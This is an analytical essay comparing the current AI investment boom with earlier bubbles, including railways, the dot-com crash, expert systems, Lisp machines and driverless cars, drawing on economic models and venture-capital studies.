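The Nasdaq index reached 5,132 on March 10, 2000, more than five times its level when the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995. By September 23, 2002, it had fallen to 1,185, a drop of 77%. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) puts the loss in market value at $4.4 trillion, including $1 trillion at Silicon Valley's 150 largest companies.

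The two largest real investments of the internet boom were long-distance fiber-optic cable in America and licenses for third-generation (3G) networks, which European mobile operators bought at auction. Odlyzko estimates that each cost on the order of 100 billion dollars or euros. The American fiber therefore cost about 1% of one year's GDP, spread over several years. Relative to the economy, the railway boom was more than ten times larger.

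Like the railway builders, the companies that built internet networks badly overestimated demand. Executives at WorldCom, a large American telecoms company, told audiences that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would mean about 300,000-fold growth in five years. Traffic was really doubling about once a year, which means about 32-fold growth in five years. Although that is still very fast, a company that had built for the higher figure would have left almost all of its network unused.

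Shareholders in telecoms and internet companies bore most of the losses. Venture investors' returns depended heavily on timing. Goldfarb and colleagues cite an estimate by Hendershott that a dollar of venture money invested in internet companies between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all of the gain came from a handful of companies that investors had backed between 1995 and 1997, so a venture fund that started in 1999 had missed them.

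Much of the fiber lay unused for years and later carried ordinary internet traffic, often under new owners who had bought it cheaply. The European licenses gave operators only the right to use certain radio frequencies. The operators still had to build the networks, and the governments kept the money paid for the licenses.

### Startups that tried to get big fast

The boom also affected what founders tried to build. Many investors believed the largest company in each market would be nearly impossible to dislodge, so they favored a strategy called "Get Big Fast", in which a startup spent heavily to win customers before its rivals did. This makes sense for a service that becomes more useful as more people join, such as an auction site, but investors applied it to almost every kind of internet business, with little evidence that it worked.

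Goldfarb and colleagues tested the strategy on business plans sent to a single American venture fund between 1998 and 2002. Because the fund turned down almost all of them, the sample includes startups that raised no money as well as ones that raised millions elsewhere. The researchers limited their analysis to the 788 internet companies that had launched a website and offered something for sale, 48% of which were still operating in 2004.

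Internet companies closed at a surprisingly ordinary rate after 1999, about 14% a year. American carmakers disappeared at about 15% a year between 1900 and 1909, and television makers at the same rate in the early 1950s. The stock market crash destroyed a great deal of wealth but did not wipe out the companies that offered services online.

Companies that raised venture money were no more likely to survive than those that did not, and the amount they raised made no measurable difference. One would normally expect funded startups to do better, since investors choose promising ones and the money helps them through bad years. Of the 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million each, $2.92 billion in total, 69 closed, 17 were sold or went public, and 52 remained private. The closures and exits produced a combined return of −44.5% a year. If the 52 remaining companies eventually did as well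 as the 17, the whole group would have earned 11.1% a year, an outcome the researchers consider optimistic.

Goldfarb and colleagues explain the strategy's popularity with a model of herding. Each venture investor has some private information about whether a startup needs to be large, and can also see what size of startup rivals are funding. After enough large investments in a row, the next investor can reasonably ignore their own doubts and copy the others. From then on, no new information enters the market until the early projects produce results.

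The same model offers a reason why funding collapsed instead of shifting to smaller startups. Outside investors in a venture fund can see that its projects are failing, but they cannot easily tell whether the managers have changed their approach. They also know that the managers share in gains but not losses, so they stop investing. Commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

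The researchers suspect that the boom produced too few internet startups. A founder who believed that only a giant could succeed might not have started a modest company, especially if a well-funded rival already existed. The high survival rate fits this idea, but the researchers acknowledge that it is the only direct evidence for it. Survival is also an imperfect measure. They counted 57 acquired companies as survivors, and a venture investor might close a small profitable business that its founder would happily have run for years.

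The lesson for AI depends on the product. A company that trains its own leading models needs billions of dollars because it must pay for computing before it has anything to sell, while one that sells scheduling software built on someone else's model needs far less. If investors insist that both grow at the same pace, the software company may spend its money on customers it cannot keep.

### Three explanations of technology bubbles

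In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that such booms are part of a sequence lasting about half a century. During the first phase, the installation period, financiers invest heavily in a new technology, build more infrastructure than anyone yet needs, and drive up share prices. A crash follows. In the deployment period after the crash, established companies and governments learn to use what the boom left behind, and the benefits spread through the economy. Perez finds this pattern in five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including the railways and the rise of computing.

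The railways fit Perez's sequence well. British shareholders lost money in the 1840s, and the country then spent decades extending and using the network. But Perez chose technologies that had transformed the economy, so each of them was bound to have a deployment period. The sequence is also hard to apply to AI, because it leads to opposite forecasts depending on whether one treats AI as a late stage of the computing revolution, whose crash came in 2000, or as the start of a new revolution whose crash is still to come.

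Perez attributes the boom to investors' excesses. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which prices rise and crash although every investor is rational. At first, nobody knows whether a new technology will make the economy more productive, so a few small companies try it out and everyone watches their results. The rest of the economy adopts the technology only if the expected gain in productivity is large enough:

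expected gain ≥ −log(1 − κ) ÷ A + ½(γ − 1) × A × σ²

Here κ is the share of capital lost in switching to the new technology, A grows with the time left to enjoy the benefits, γ measures how much people dislike risk, and σ² is the remaining uncertainty. The first term covers the capital lost in switching. The second is the extra gain people demand because the technology might turn out worse than expected after they commit to it.

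Good results from the small companies affect their share prices in two ways. They raise expected profits, which pushes prices up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, which makes the shares riskier. While the technology is a small part of the economy, investors can offset its failure with other holdings. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would hurt all of those holdings at once, so investors demand a higher return, which pushes prices down.

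Suppose a company will pay $1 a share next year and investors expect payments to grow 5% a year. If they require a return of 8%, the share is worth $1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about $33. Good news raises expected growth to 6%, and the price climbs to $50. Then adoption of the new technology across the economy becomes likely, investors start to require 12%, and the price falls to about $17, even though the company's prospects are better than at the start.

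Pástor and Veronesi found some of the expected signs in real markets. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq became twice as sensitive to movements in the overall market. American railroad shares also became more sensitive in the 1850s, and then fell further than other shares in 1857.

However, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) shows that the crash in the model depends on an artificial assumption that the economy has only one chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from never adopting to adopting almost immediately, so risk jumps. If people can adopt whenever they like, each piece of good news only brings the expected adoption date a little closer. Risk then rises gradually, profits rise faster, and share prices climb throughout.

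Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the pattern the model requires, prices falling while profits are still improving. They did not find it in the internet crash, when profitability fell along with prices, or in AI shares between October 2022 and December 2025, when both rose. The fall in Nvidia's share price in autumn 2026 looks more like this pattern, since the company's revenue was still doubling. But this is weak evidence because it covers only a few weeks of trading in a company that had just lost its chief executive.

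Uncertainty can explain high prices in a simpler way, which Gutierrez and Ready's criticism doesn't affect. Take a company that will pay $1 a share next year, with a required return of 10%. If its payments will certainly grow 5% a year, the share is worth $20. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%. The share is worth about $14 in the first case and $33 in the second, so its average value is about $24, which is higher even though average growth is the same. If growth turns out to be 3%, the price drops 40%, and newspapers will probably call it a bubble even though investors made no mistake.

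In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch take a more practical approach and look for the conditions under which a new technology attracts a bubble. They list four:

- Uncertainty about who will profit from the technology, and how.
- Pure-play companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it, so that investors can bet on it directly.
- Novice investors, who have little experience of earlier booms.
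- A shared story about the future that is easy to repeat.

The railway and internet booms both had popular stories about how the new technology would change things. Odlyzko notes that people in the 1840s talked of "railway speed" much as people in the 1990s talked of "internet time", and both phrases implied that everything would now change faster. Both booms also had pure-play companies. The evidence on novice investors is weaker, given what Campbell and Turner found about railway shareholders.

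AI clearly meets the conditions of uncertainty and a shared story. Until recently, ordinary investors who wanted to bet on AI models mostly had to buy shares in Microsoft or Google's parent company, which also have other large businesses. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave the public a very large pure-play company. These conditions help explain why money rushes in, but investors cannot use them to predict when prices will fall. Internet shares met all four conditions in 1996, and the Nasdaq kept rising until 2000.

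### How often sharp rises end in crashes

Greenwood, Shleifer and You found that 21 of 40 sharp price rises in American industries ended in a crash. Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017) reports that, in the same data, a crash followed in only 14% of randomly chosen two-year periods. An industry whose shares had doubled was therefore almost four times as likely to crash as usual.

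If the 40 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. The real uncertainty is larger because some of the cases belong to the same boom. For example, cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all qualified around 1929.

To address this, Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test on industries in other countries from 1985 to 2014. Crashes were again much more likely after sharp price rises, but average returns were no lower. Rising share issuance and high volatility were warning signs abroad as well. Abrupt rises, in which most of the gain came late, were more dangerous than steady ones. After they corrected for having tested many possible signs, at least five still helped predict returns.

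Based on their price rise alone, AI shares have about a one in two chance of crashing. A large wave of new shares, such as the record listings of SpaceX and Anthropic in the same year, would justify a higher estimate.

### Does technology follow Gartner's hype cycle?

The curve of expectations on Gartner's chart rises steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs gently to a plateau, where the technology is in everyday use. Gerard, a technology writer critical of the chart, traces it to a 1995 report by the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn, who adapted an earlier graph. Every year, Gartner's analysts decide where on the curve to place each technology, but the curve always has the same shape, so the chart cannot show a technology taking a different path.

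Researchers have checked whether technologies follow the hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and found that the records did not consistently match it. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that their patterns of hype varied a lot.

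In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed the annual hype cycle charts and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. The Economist extended his work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. Many others spread without a slump, and six in ten of those that slump never recover. These estimates imply that only about half of the technologies slump at all.

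These checks are limited because they rely on Gartner's choice of technologies and its analysts' judgment of where each one stood. A technology may also vanish from the chart because Gartner renamed it or merged it with another. Still, if the cycle were a general law, it should appear most clearly in Gartner's own records. A manager who hears that AI is "in the trough" therefore has no reason to assume a recovery will follow.

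### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People remember the railway and internet booms because they were huge, ended badly and involved technologies that changed the world. Anyone who compares AI only with these two will conclude that it is headed for a crash and then lasting success. Less famous cases had more varied outcomes. Railway investors of the 1830s made money, and many of the industries in Greenwood and colleagues' sample never crashed.

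The selection also works in the other direction, because failed technologies leave few traces. In Pástor and Veronesi's standard example, people initially expect a new technology to bring no productivity gain on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points a year. The economy adopts the technology only if they come to expect a gain of about four points a year, and fewer than one technology in six can reach that threshold. Historians then study the few that did, already knowing that they were adopted, which investors at the time could not know.

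Demand for AI has so far been stronger than demand for railways was. Railway revenue grew two and a half times between 1845 and 1852, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year and the company ran short of computing power. But the railway boom is also a reason for caution about such figures. The first railways connected busy places and paid well, and investors used those profits to predict what thousands more miles would earn. Programmers may be unusually good customers for AI, and their spending may be a poor guide to what other professions will pay.

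The most important difference is how long the assets last. If investors want a return of 10% a year, each dollar spent on a railway line that lasts fifty years must bring in about 10 cents a year after running costs, while a dollar spent on chips that last five years must bring in about 26 cents. If customers arrive ten years late, the railway can still earn money from them for forty years, but the chips are already scrap. The fiber networks lasted long enough for traffic to catch up. Data center buildings and power lines would also remain usable, but they are only part of the cost.

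Surplus railway lines held down investors' returns for decades. Chips don't last as long, so a surplus of them would disappear within a few years if companies stopped buying new ones. That would do little to help the owners of the old chips, particularly if newer machines did the same work more cheaply. In the late 1980s, the makers of Lisp machines, which were specialized computers for AI, lost business in this way to cheaper ordinary computers.

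## Earlier booms and busts in AI

The Lisp machine makers failed as part of a wider collapse in the late 1980s, when customers lost interest in AI software, the startups that sold it shrank, and the American military cut back its AI research. About thirty years later, driverless car companies went through a boom and slump. Both episodes were tiny compared with the railway boom, but they are better evidence of how a boom changes the products that get built, because they involved AI startups and their investors.

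### The government cuts of the 1970s

An earlier slump in AI, in the 1970s, came mostly from cuts in government funding rather than from investors. In 1973 James Lighthill wrote a report for the British government that strongly criticized AI work at the country's universities, and the Science Research Council cut its AI funding. British AI took ten years to recover, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), Phillips's MIT thesis on AI startups. In America much of the money came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA reduced its support in the late 1970s because AI had produced little of clear military use. It also began to fund specific projects instead of whole institutions, which made it harder for AI researchers to get money.

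Historians disagree about how serious the funding cuts of the 1970s were. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates the first "AI winter" from the mid-1970s to 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s and that the first AI winter never happened. The cuts were to public grants and did not follow a boom in AI shares. They pushed American researchers towards industry, and some of them started the AI companies of the 1980s.

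### What the expert systems companies sold

An expert system is a program that uses hand-written rules to do the work of a specialist. Engineers interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the rules on test cases and corrected the ones that led to mistakes. A separate program, the inference engine, selected which rules to apply. The engine contained no rules about any particular subject, so a company could sell it alone, as a "shell", and customers could add rules about medicine, lending or machine repair.

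The most famous success was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out which parts each customer's order required. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, according to Senator, investment in expert systems had reached about $1 billion a year. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. Four startups (Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group) led the market for shells and consulting.

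Governments paid for much of the boom too. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation Project, a national effort to build thinking computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, campaigned for huge public investment in expert systems to stop Japan from overtaking America. He had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he stood to gain from this spending. In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military uses for AI, including self-driving vehicles.

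Shells were a poor business. Most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, and a customer who bought an empty shell still had to do that. Customers wanted finished systems for their own industry, so the startups gradually turned to building them one at a time. Haigh made this point to former executives at a meeting recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019). Most of their companies had real customers and had reached revenues of $10 million to $30 million, though he had expected to hear about companies that spent venture money without ever having a proper business. But building systems one at a time made them consulting companies, which rarely grow as fast as venture investors need because they have to hire more people to do more work, whereas a software company can produce another copy for almost nothing.

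The finished systems also needed constant attention. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million. That was well worth paying to save $40 million, but few companies had a problem that expensive. Expert systems were unreliable on cases near the limits of their rules, and they often handled only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illnesses well saved doctors little time, because diagnosis takes up little of their day.

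At the same meeting, Peter Friedland blamed part of the industry's disappearance on venture capital. He said investors needed a stock market listing or a sale, so few startups could have stayed independent for long, whatever they made. Burton Grad, who led the discussion, disagreed "violently" and pointed to relational databases, which store business records in linked tables. Database startups also came out of university research and faced similar skepticism, yet Oracle became one of the world's most successful companies. Grad has the better argument about why the market failed, but Friedland's point helps explain why the companies' names disappeared even where their products still had users.

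In another session of the Computer History Museum meeting, a founder named McCune described a self-funded research company that never planned to go public, or "even to make money". It built decision-making systems for DARPA, other federal agencies and some commercial customers. Such a company could choose projects without considering who might buy its shares, but it depended on government budgets.

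### Why Lisp machines lost their market

Programmers wrote most AI software in Lisp, a language that ran badly on the computers of the 1970s. A Lisp list can hold numbers, text or other lists, so the computer has to keep checking what kind of item each one is. Lisp machines attached a short label to each item and checked the label in hardware. They also had more room for large programs, and each programmer had their own machine instead of sharing one with the rest of a laboratory.

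Symbolics, founded in 1980 mostly by people from MIT, was the biggest maker of Lisp machines. Its technical summary lists nineteen typical uses, from expert systems to chip design and film animation. American Express used an expert system on Symbolics machines to help staff spot fraudulent card purchases, and reportedly earned an annual return of 45% to 67% on the investment.

Symbolics then faced competition from workstations, powerful general-purpose computers for a single user. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a workstation from Sun Microsystems started at $14,000 and ran Lisp well enough for most programmers. These figures come from *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT course paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues based partly on interviews with the founders. Between 1986 and 1988, Symbolics' annual product revenue fell from $101.6 million to $55.6 million. Its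 service revenue doubled to $25.5 million, which made up for only part of the decline.

Symbolics had problems besides price. *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, by Symbolics co-founder Weinreb, explains that the company did well with programmers who used its machines to write software. To grow, it also needed other companies to write products that ran on them, but only one ever made a product exclusively for Symbolics. Workstations from different makers could all run much the same Unix software, and they used Intel and Motorola chips that got faster and cheaper every year. Symbolics had to pay for its own chips, operating system and even monitors out of a few thousand sales.

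Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories. Nvidia also makes specialized hardware for AI, but it can spread the cost of a new chip over enormous sales, which was the advantage Sun had over Symbolics. Senator points out that today's AI chips come from some of the best-funded companies in the world and work alongside other computing equipment.

Many of Symbolics' customers were also spending government money. Graylin and colleagues attribute much of the demand to the "Star Wars" missile defense program. Weinreb disputes this, but agrees that DARPA grants paid for many of the machines. As in circular financing, sales depended on outside funding that could end.

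After a series of late launches, venture investors on the board forced Symbolics to cut costs, so it canceled a project with Intel to run Lisp programs on ordinary processors, and delayed or dropped work on a chip that would have made its own machines cheaper. Graylin and colleagues think these cuts may have contributed to the company's downfall. Their interviewees included the former chief executive, Russell Noftsker, whom the board had forced out, so the investors' side may be missing. Symbolics had also spent lavishly on offices and let its engineers pursue whatever interested them. It later sold Lisp for personal computers and plug-in boards for other companies' machines, but Weinreb considers the boards "too little, too late".

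Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993. Two years later its assets sold for about $535,000, and shareholders got nothing. The Chinese outlet Beating gives these details in Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles", 2026). Investors who bought Symbolics shares near the peak paid too much, though sales had been growing quickly until 1986.

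Research shrank along with the companies. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its self-driving land vehicle, and it later moved money from AI to high-performance computing. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, reports that DARPA cut its expert systems funding from $5.2 million to $3 million around 1989. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

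Much of the technology survived in other products. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their software, and cheaper shells became available on personal computers. Some of Lisp's best ideas, such as automatic memory management, entered mainstream programming languages. Knowledge about particular industries was easier to lose. Peter Hart, who co-founded the expert systems company Syntelligence, recalled that after the company was sold, what it had learned stayed in private hands and never got back to universities. The market analyst Paul Harmon replied that such knowledge would have gone out of date within a year or two anyway.

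Almost all the 1980s money also went to one kind of AI, programs that follow hand-written rules. The leading textbooks barely mentioned neural networks, which learn from examples instead. Researchers kept working on neural networks under names such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning", and today's AI models are neural networks. Investors didn't cause this neglect, which began before the boom. But someone who correctly predicted in 1985 that AI would become enormously valuable would have found mostly the wrong companies to invest in.

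### The driverless car boom

DARPA's abandoned vehicle project had funded work at Carnegie Mellon University, and later driverless cars built on that work. By 2016 carmakers thought the technology was nearly ready. That year Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2017 General Motors promised driverless taxi fleets in several cities by 2019.

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving startup they had backed, in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began charging passengers in June of that year, three years late and only in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after Cruise had lost more than $10 billion. Ford and General Motors turned to driver assistance, which helps a human driver instead of replacing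 one. It is less ambitious, but carmakers can sell it in ordinary cars straight away.

Among the companies in the Beating study, funding for driverless cars fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026 (all in 2025 dollars). The second wave of funding is much more concentrated than the first. Cruise, the largest recipient between 2016 and 2021, took 23% of the money raised by 35 companies, while Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo took 68% of the money raised by 30 companies between 2024 and 2026. The 27 companies outside the top three in the later period shared 21%.

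Beating compares the first wave to an expensive audition in which road tests and accidents eliminated most of the dozens of self-driving companies, so investors then knew which to choose. This is plausible, but Waymo also had an unusually patient owner. It began as a Google project in 2009, and a typical venture fund started that year would have been due to close in 2019, long before the second wave. Cruise also had a rich owner and still failed, so money alone doesn't explain Waymo's lead.

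### The Beating study of 914 AI companies

Beating's study, published on December 3, 2026, covers fifteen AI themes since 1956, including expert systems, speech recognition, computer vision, driverless cars and large language models. The researchers looked for companies that mattered in each theme, using industry rankings, stock exchange listings, databases of dead startups and research reports. They then traced each company's funding, valuation, founders and fate. The resulting dataset contains 914 companies and 1,742 funding and valuation events, drawn from 4,899 sources.

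This method favors prominent companies. It would rarely include a startup that raised $2 million and quietly closed, so we can't use the study to estimate how often AI startups fail. Its dollar totals are more reliable than its company counts because a few well-known companies receive most of the money. Even so, Waymo's 68% is a share of the funding in the database, which may leave out smaller rivals.

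The study also collected 239 public promises and predictions with a target year. It lists outcomes for 124 of them and concludes that people kept 13 of those, about 10%, on time.

| Outcome | Promises | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 | 10% |
| Kept late | 5 | 4% |
| Partly kept | 17 | 14% |
| Not kept so far | 89 | 72% |

Many of the other 115 probably have target years that haven't arrived yet. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about driverless cars and robots, and kept five on time, so the overall rate depends heavily on his record. Driverless cars account for 95 of the promises, and six of those have come true.

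For the 89 promises not yet kept, the median time elapsed is 3.7 times the time promised. Beating concludes that an AI product promised within three years may take more than ten. But this multiple grows for as long as a promise goes unkept. A promise made in 2016 for 2019 stood at 3.3 times in 2026 and will reach 4.3 times in 2029 if it is still unkept. The five promises kept late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as planned, which is a better guide to delay but a very small sample.

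Beating also argues that optimistic dates are a way to raise money, and that much research would never have been funded without them. The driverless car promises fit this idea. A proper test would compare companies that promised early dates with similar companies that promised later ones, which the study doesn't do.

Worldwide private investment in AI, as measured by Stanford University's AI Index, fell 28% between 2021 and 2023 and then more than tripled by 2025. Funding for some individual themes fell much further. Business AI and office automation dropped 86% in the two years after 2021, medical AI dropped 75% after peaking in 2021, and computer vision dropped 67% after 2020. A theme's funding fell by more than half from the year before in 14 of the 84 cases where the comparison was possible. Meanwhile, funding for companies developing the most advanced AI models rose from $1.1 billion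 in 2022 to $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

Beating describes investors as moving from one AI theme to another without leaving the field, except in the late 1980s, when money and people left AI altogether. Some of the steadiness in total investment is arithmetic, because a total varies less than its parts when they peak in different years. The totals also can't show that the same investors moved between themes. Much of the recent money came from cloud companies, chipmakers and government funds that had not previously invested in AI on this scale.

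Investors would find it harder now to move their money to other areas of AI. In 2026, driverless cars, AI chips and AI drug discovery together raised about $43 billion in Beating's data. If funding for the leading model companies halved, those three areas would have to raise more than four times as much to make up the difference.

### Beating's index of investment heat

To compare years, Beating combined five measures into an index: the time between a company's funding rounds, the growth of its valuation, the share of rounds at a lower valuation than before, the share of rounds worth $1 billion or more, and AI's share of American venture investment. It took each measure's difference from its 2016–2026 median, divided that by how much the measure usually varies, set the signs so that higher always meant hotter, and averaged the five. A score of zero is therefore about normal for those eleven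 years.

The index stood at 2.43 in 2026, 1.01 in 2025 and −0.13 in 2021. The low score for 2021 is surprising because people often remember that year as the peak of the last technology boom. Beating's explanation is that investors were putting large sums into many areas then, including cryptocurrency and financial technology, and AI was only one of them.

| Measure | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time between funding rounds | 15 months | 7 months |
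| Annualized rise in valuation | 1.88-fold | 3.52-fold |
| Rounds of $1 billion or more | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| AI's share of American venture investment | 35.3% | 82.7% |

The share of billion-dollar rounds raises the 2026 score the most, and it also depends the most on which companies are included. The 17.8% figure is far higher than the share among all AI startups because the database concentrates on famous companies. Without this measure, the average of the other four would still be about 1.5, and 2026 would remain the hottest year.

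Fundraising sped up abruptly in 2025. The median time between rounds was 13 months before then and 7.9 months afterwards. The researchers shuffled the years at random 300 times and never got a break as sharp, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had hardly changed the pace. Beating attributes the later change to the arrival of investors who could commit tens of billions of dollars at once. However, the time between rounds can only be measured for companies that raise again, so the index can rise while ordinary startups struggle to find new investors.

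A high score doesn't mean investors are overpaying, because none of the five measures compares a company's price with its earnings. The index covers only eleven years, so we can't use it to compare 2026 with the internet boom.

### Ideas and people that moved to the next boom

Funding has recovered for AI chips and AI drug discovery, as it has for driverless cars. In Beating's data, annual funding for AI chips rose from $0.9 billion in 2023 to $15.4 billion in 2026, and funding for AI drug discovery rose from $0.1 billion in 2022 to $8.9 billion in 2026. One company, Isomorphic Labs, raised 55% of the money in the second wave of drug discovery. Investors returned to these fields but mostly chose a few large companies, so a small startup with a different design may have gained little.

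Engineers also carry their skills from one boom to the next, especially in China. Among founders of Chinese companies that make large language models, 22% came from companies in the previous wave of AI, most often in computer vision. Among founders of Chinese companies that make AI-controlled robots, 29% did, most often from driverless car companies. In America, only 8.5% of the founders of leading model companies came from the previous wave, while 38% came from other leading AI labs and 27% from large technology companies. Weinreb made a similar move in 1988, when he and several colleagues left Symbolics to start a very successful company that built a database for C++, a language that ran on ordinary computers.

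## Studies of what venture investors fund when money is plentiful

Symbolics and many of the driverless car companies raised money easily and then failed. Their histories don't show whether investors had become careless or knowingly backed riskier ideas, because either can end in failure. Economists have tried to separate the two explanations by comparing thousands of startups funded in busy and quiet periods.

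### Startups that raised their first money in hot markets

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had become of them by the end of 2010. They measured how active the market was by counting the other startups that raised a first round in the same quarter. On average, 213 startups did so in an active quarter and 95 in a less active one.

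| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Average first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Startups that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Startups that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from the first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only companies that went public. Startups from active quarters failed more often, but the successful ones were worth more and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

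These are raw averages, so the researchers also adjusted for industry, location, the size of the first round and other differences. Startups first funded in a fairly busy quarter still had a 35% chance of failure, compared with 20% for those first funded in a fairly quiet one. Those that went public were also valued at $54 million more, compared with others that listed in the same year. When startups first funded during the internet boom, between 1998 and 2000, were excluded, the link between a busy market and failure was less than half as strong, but the link with IPO value hardly changed.

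### Lower standards or bolder bets

The IPO values and patents suggest that more startups fail in hot markets because investors become more willing to experiment. They back ideas that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they worked, so both failures and large successes become more common. Investors with too much money might instead be accepting worse companies, but then the successes from hot markets should be no better than usual.

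The hot-market startups that went public may be a more select group, since fewer of them did, but this can't explain the whole gap in the raw averages. Of every 100 startups from quiet quarters, 13 went public, at an average value of $200 million. Even if the three least valuable had been worth nothing, the other ten would have averaged $260 million, well short of the hot-market average of $376 million.

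The idea that inexperienced investors rush in during a boom and fund the failures, while experienced ones find the winners, is partly true. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's hot-market investments with the same investor's other investments. The pattern of more failures and larger successes remained, so individual investors were changing what they funded. But the larger hot-market successes came from experienced investors, those with at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced investors had similar failure rates without clearly larger successes to make up for them.

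Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that investors in hot markets fund everything they would have funded anyway, plus more radical projects. The study offers some evidence for this, based on what the deals looked like when they were made. In busy quarters, the same investors chose younger startups and had slightly fewer co-investors in each deal, after adjusting for the amount raised.

Showing that the money caused the change is harder, because an exciting new technology may attract investors and also be risky. The researchers therefore looked at money flowing into buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into buyout and venture funds together, so a good year for buyout funds tends to bring more money to venture funds. Increases in venture activity that came five to eight quarters after buyout fundraising were even more strongly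 linked to risky investments. This supports a causal effect if buyout fundraising is unrelated to the kinds of startup ideas available two years later. That is plausible but not certain, since a long rise in share prices could encourage both buyout investors and ambitious founders.

The patent evidence is also limited because the researchers matched patents only to companies that went public. We can't tell from the study whether the startups that failed were inventive or just of poor quality.

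### More money also raises prices

A boom can fund bolder startups and still be a poor time to invest, because investors pay more for each share. Gompers and Lerner (2000) found in *Money chasing deals* that venture funds paid higher valuations for new investments when more money flowed into the funds. This held after they adjusted for company characteristics and stock market prices, and when they used flows into buyout funds to isolate the effect of extra money. Prices rose most in the states with the most venture activity. The changes in valuation did not appear related to the companies' eventual success.

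Suppose a startup raises $10 million and later sells for $200 million, with no further rounds. If investors value it at $40 million including the new money, they get 25% of the company and $50 million from the sale. If competition between funds raises the valuation to $80 million, they get 12.5% and $25 million, even though the product and the sale price are the same.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's figures therefore don't show whether investors overpaid. On their raw averages, 100 startups from active quarters produced about $3.8 billion of IPO value, against $2.6 billion for 100 startups from quiet quarters. But investors put more money into the startups from active quarters, and probably got a smaller share of each company for their money. The researchers lacked the data to calculate returns, though they suspect that only the experienced investors made money on their bolder choices.

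### Why a sound startup can run out of money

Plentiful money could encourage experiments because it makes the next funding round easier to raise. Financing risk is the danger that a startup fails because nobody will fund its next round, even though its prospects have not worsened. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Douglas Leone of the venture firm Sequoia Capital wrote to a partner that any company with less than a year's cash was in trouble. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models how investors respond to financing risk.

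An investor might be choosing between two startups that each need $10 million now. The first will have results within a year. It has a 50% chance of becoming a profitable business worth $26 million and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is $13 million. If it succeeds, it can support itself whatever the state of the funding market.

The second startup is developing a more ambitious product. It has a 50% chance of having promising results and an offer from a buyer in a year, but it will still have no revenue. If other investors would fund another round, it can refuse a low offer, and the buyer has to pay $30 million. If they wouldn't, it must sell or close, and the buyer gets it for $10 million. Its expected value is therefore $15 million when funding is available and $5 million when it isn't.

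| Chance that funding is available next year | Startup with early results | More ambitious startup |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $13 million | $14 million |
| 80% | $13 million | $13 million |
| 50% | $13 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $13 million | $7 million |

The investor prefers the ambitious startup only if the chance of later funding is above 80%. Below 50%, the startup isn't worth $10 million, even though its technology is the same.

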